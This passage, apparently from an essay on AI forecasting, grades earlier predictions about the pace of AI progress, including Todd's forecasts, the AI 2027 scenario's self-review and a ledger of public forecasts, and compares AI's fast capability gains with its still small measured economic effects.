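Todd's other mistake was about which trend to follow. AI's measured abilities had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last. It did, but Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old rate and the new one. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives a strict definition under which a switch to a new mode of growth can count as a discontinuity, so the speed-up gives the jump view some support. But it was a change in the rate of improvement, and more than two years of intermediate systems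 followed it.

The surveyed researchers' date of 2054 is the most striking miss, but it isn't enough on its own to show whether AI jumped, because AI can depart from what people expect while staying on its trend. Todd gave only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a wide gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new insight, but the gap turned out to be narrow.

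Progress was faster than most forecasters expected but slower than in *AI 2027*, a scenario with a very rapid takeoff and no missing stage. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the speed they had described, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 75%, something the scenario puts a year away takes sixteen months. The scenario's revenue forecast, however, was too low. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

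Only one of the five settled forecasts in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) came true. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This seems to contradict Todd, who found that what company leaders promised within six months usually took six to eighteen months. But the Ledger picks the loudest public claims and marks each one as a hit or a miss, so a forecast that comes true a year late counts as a miss, an error Todd would consider small.

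Forecasters were most accurate about the economy, where most expected no large effect by now. AI's abilities exceeded nearly all predictions, while its measured effects on output stayed small. That combination fits both Yudkowsky's forecast and Narayanan and Kapoor's. For Christiano's forecast to hold, the economic effects have to catch up with AI's abilities before AGI arrives, and faster progress in AI leaves less time for that.
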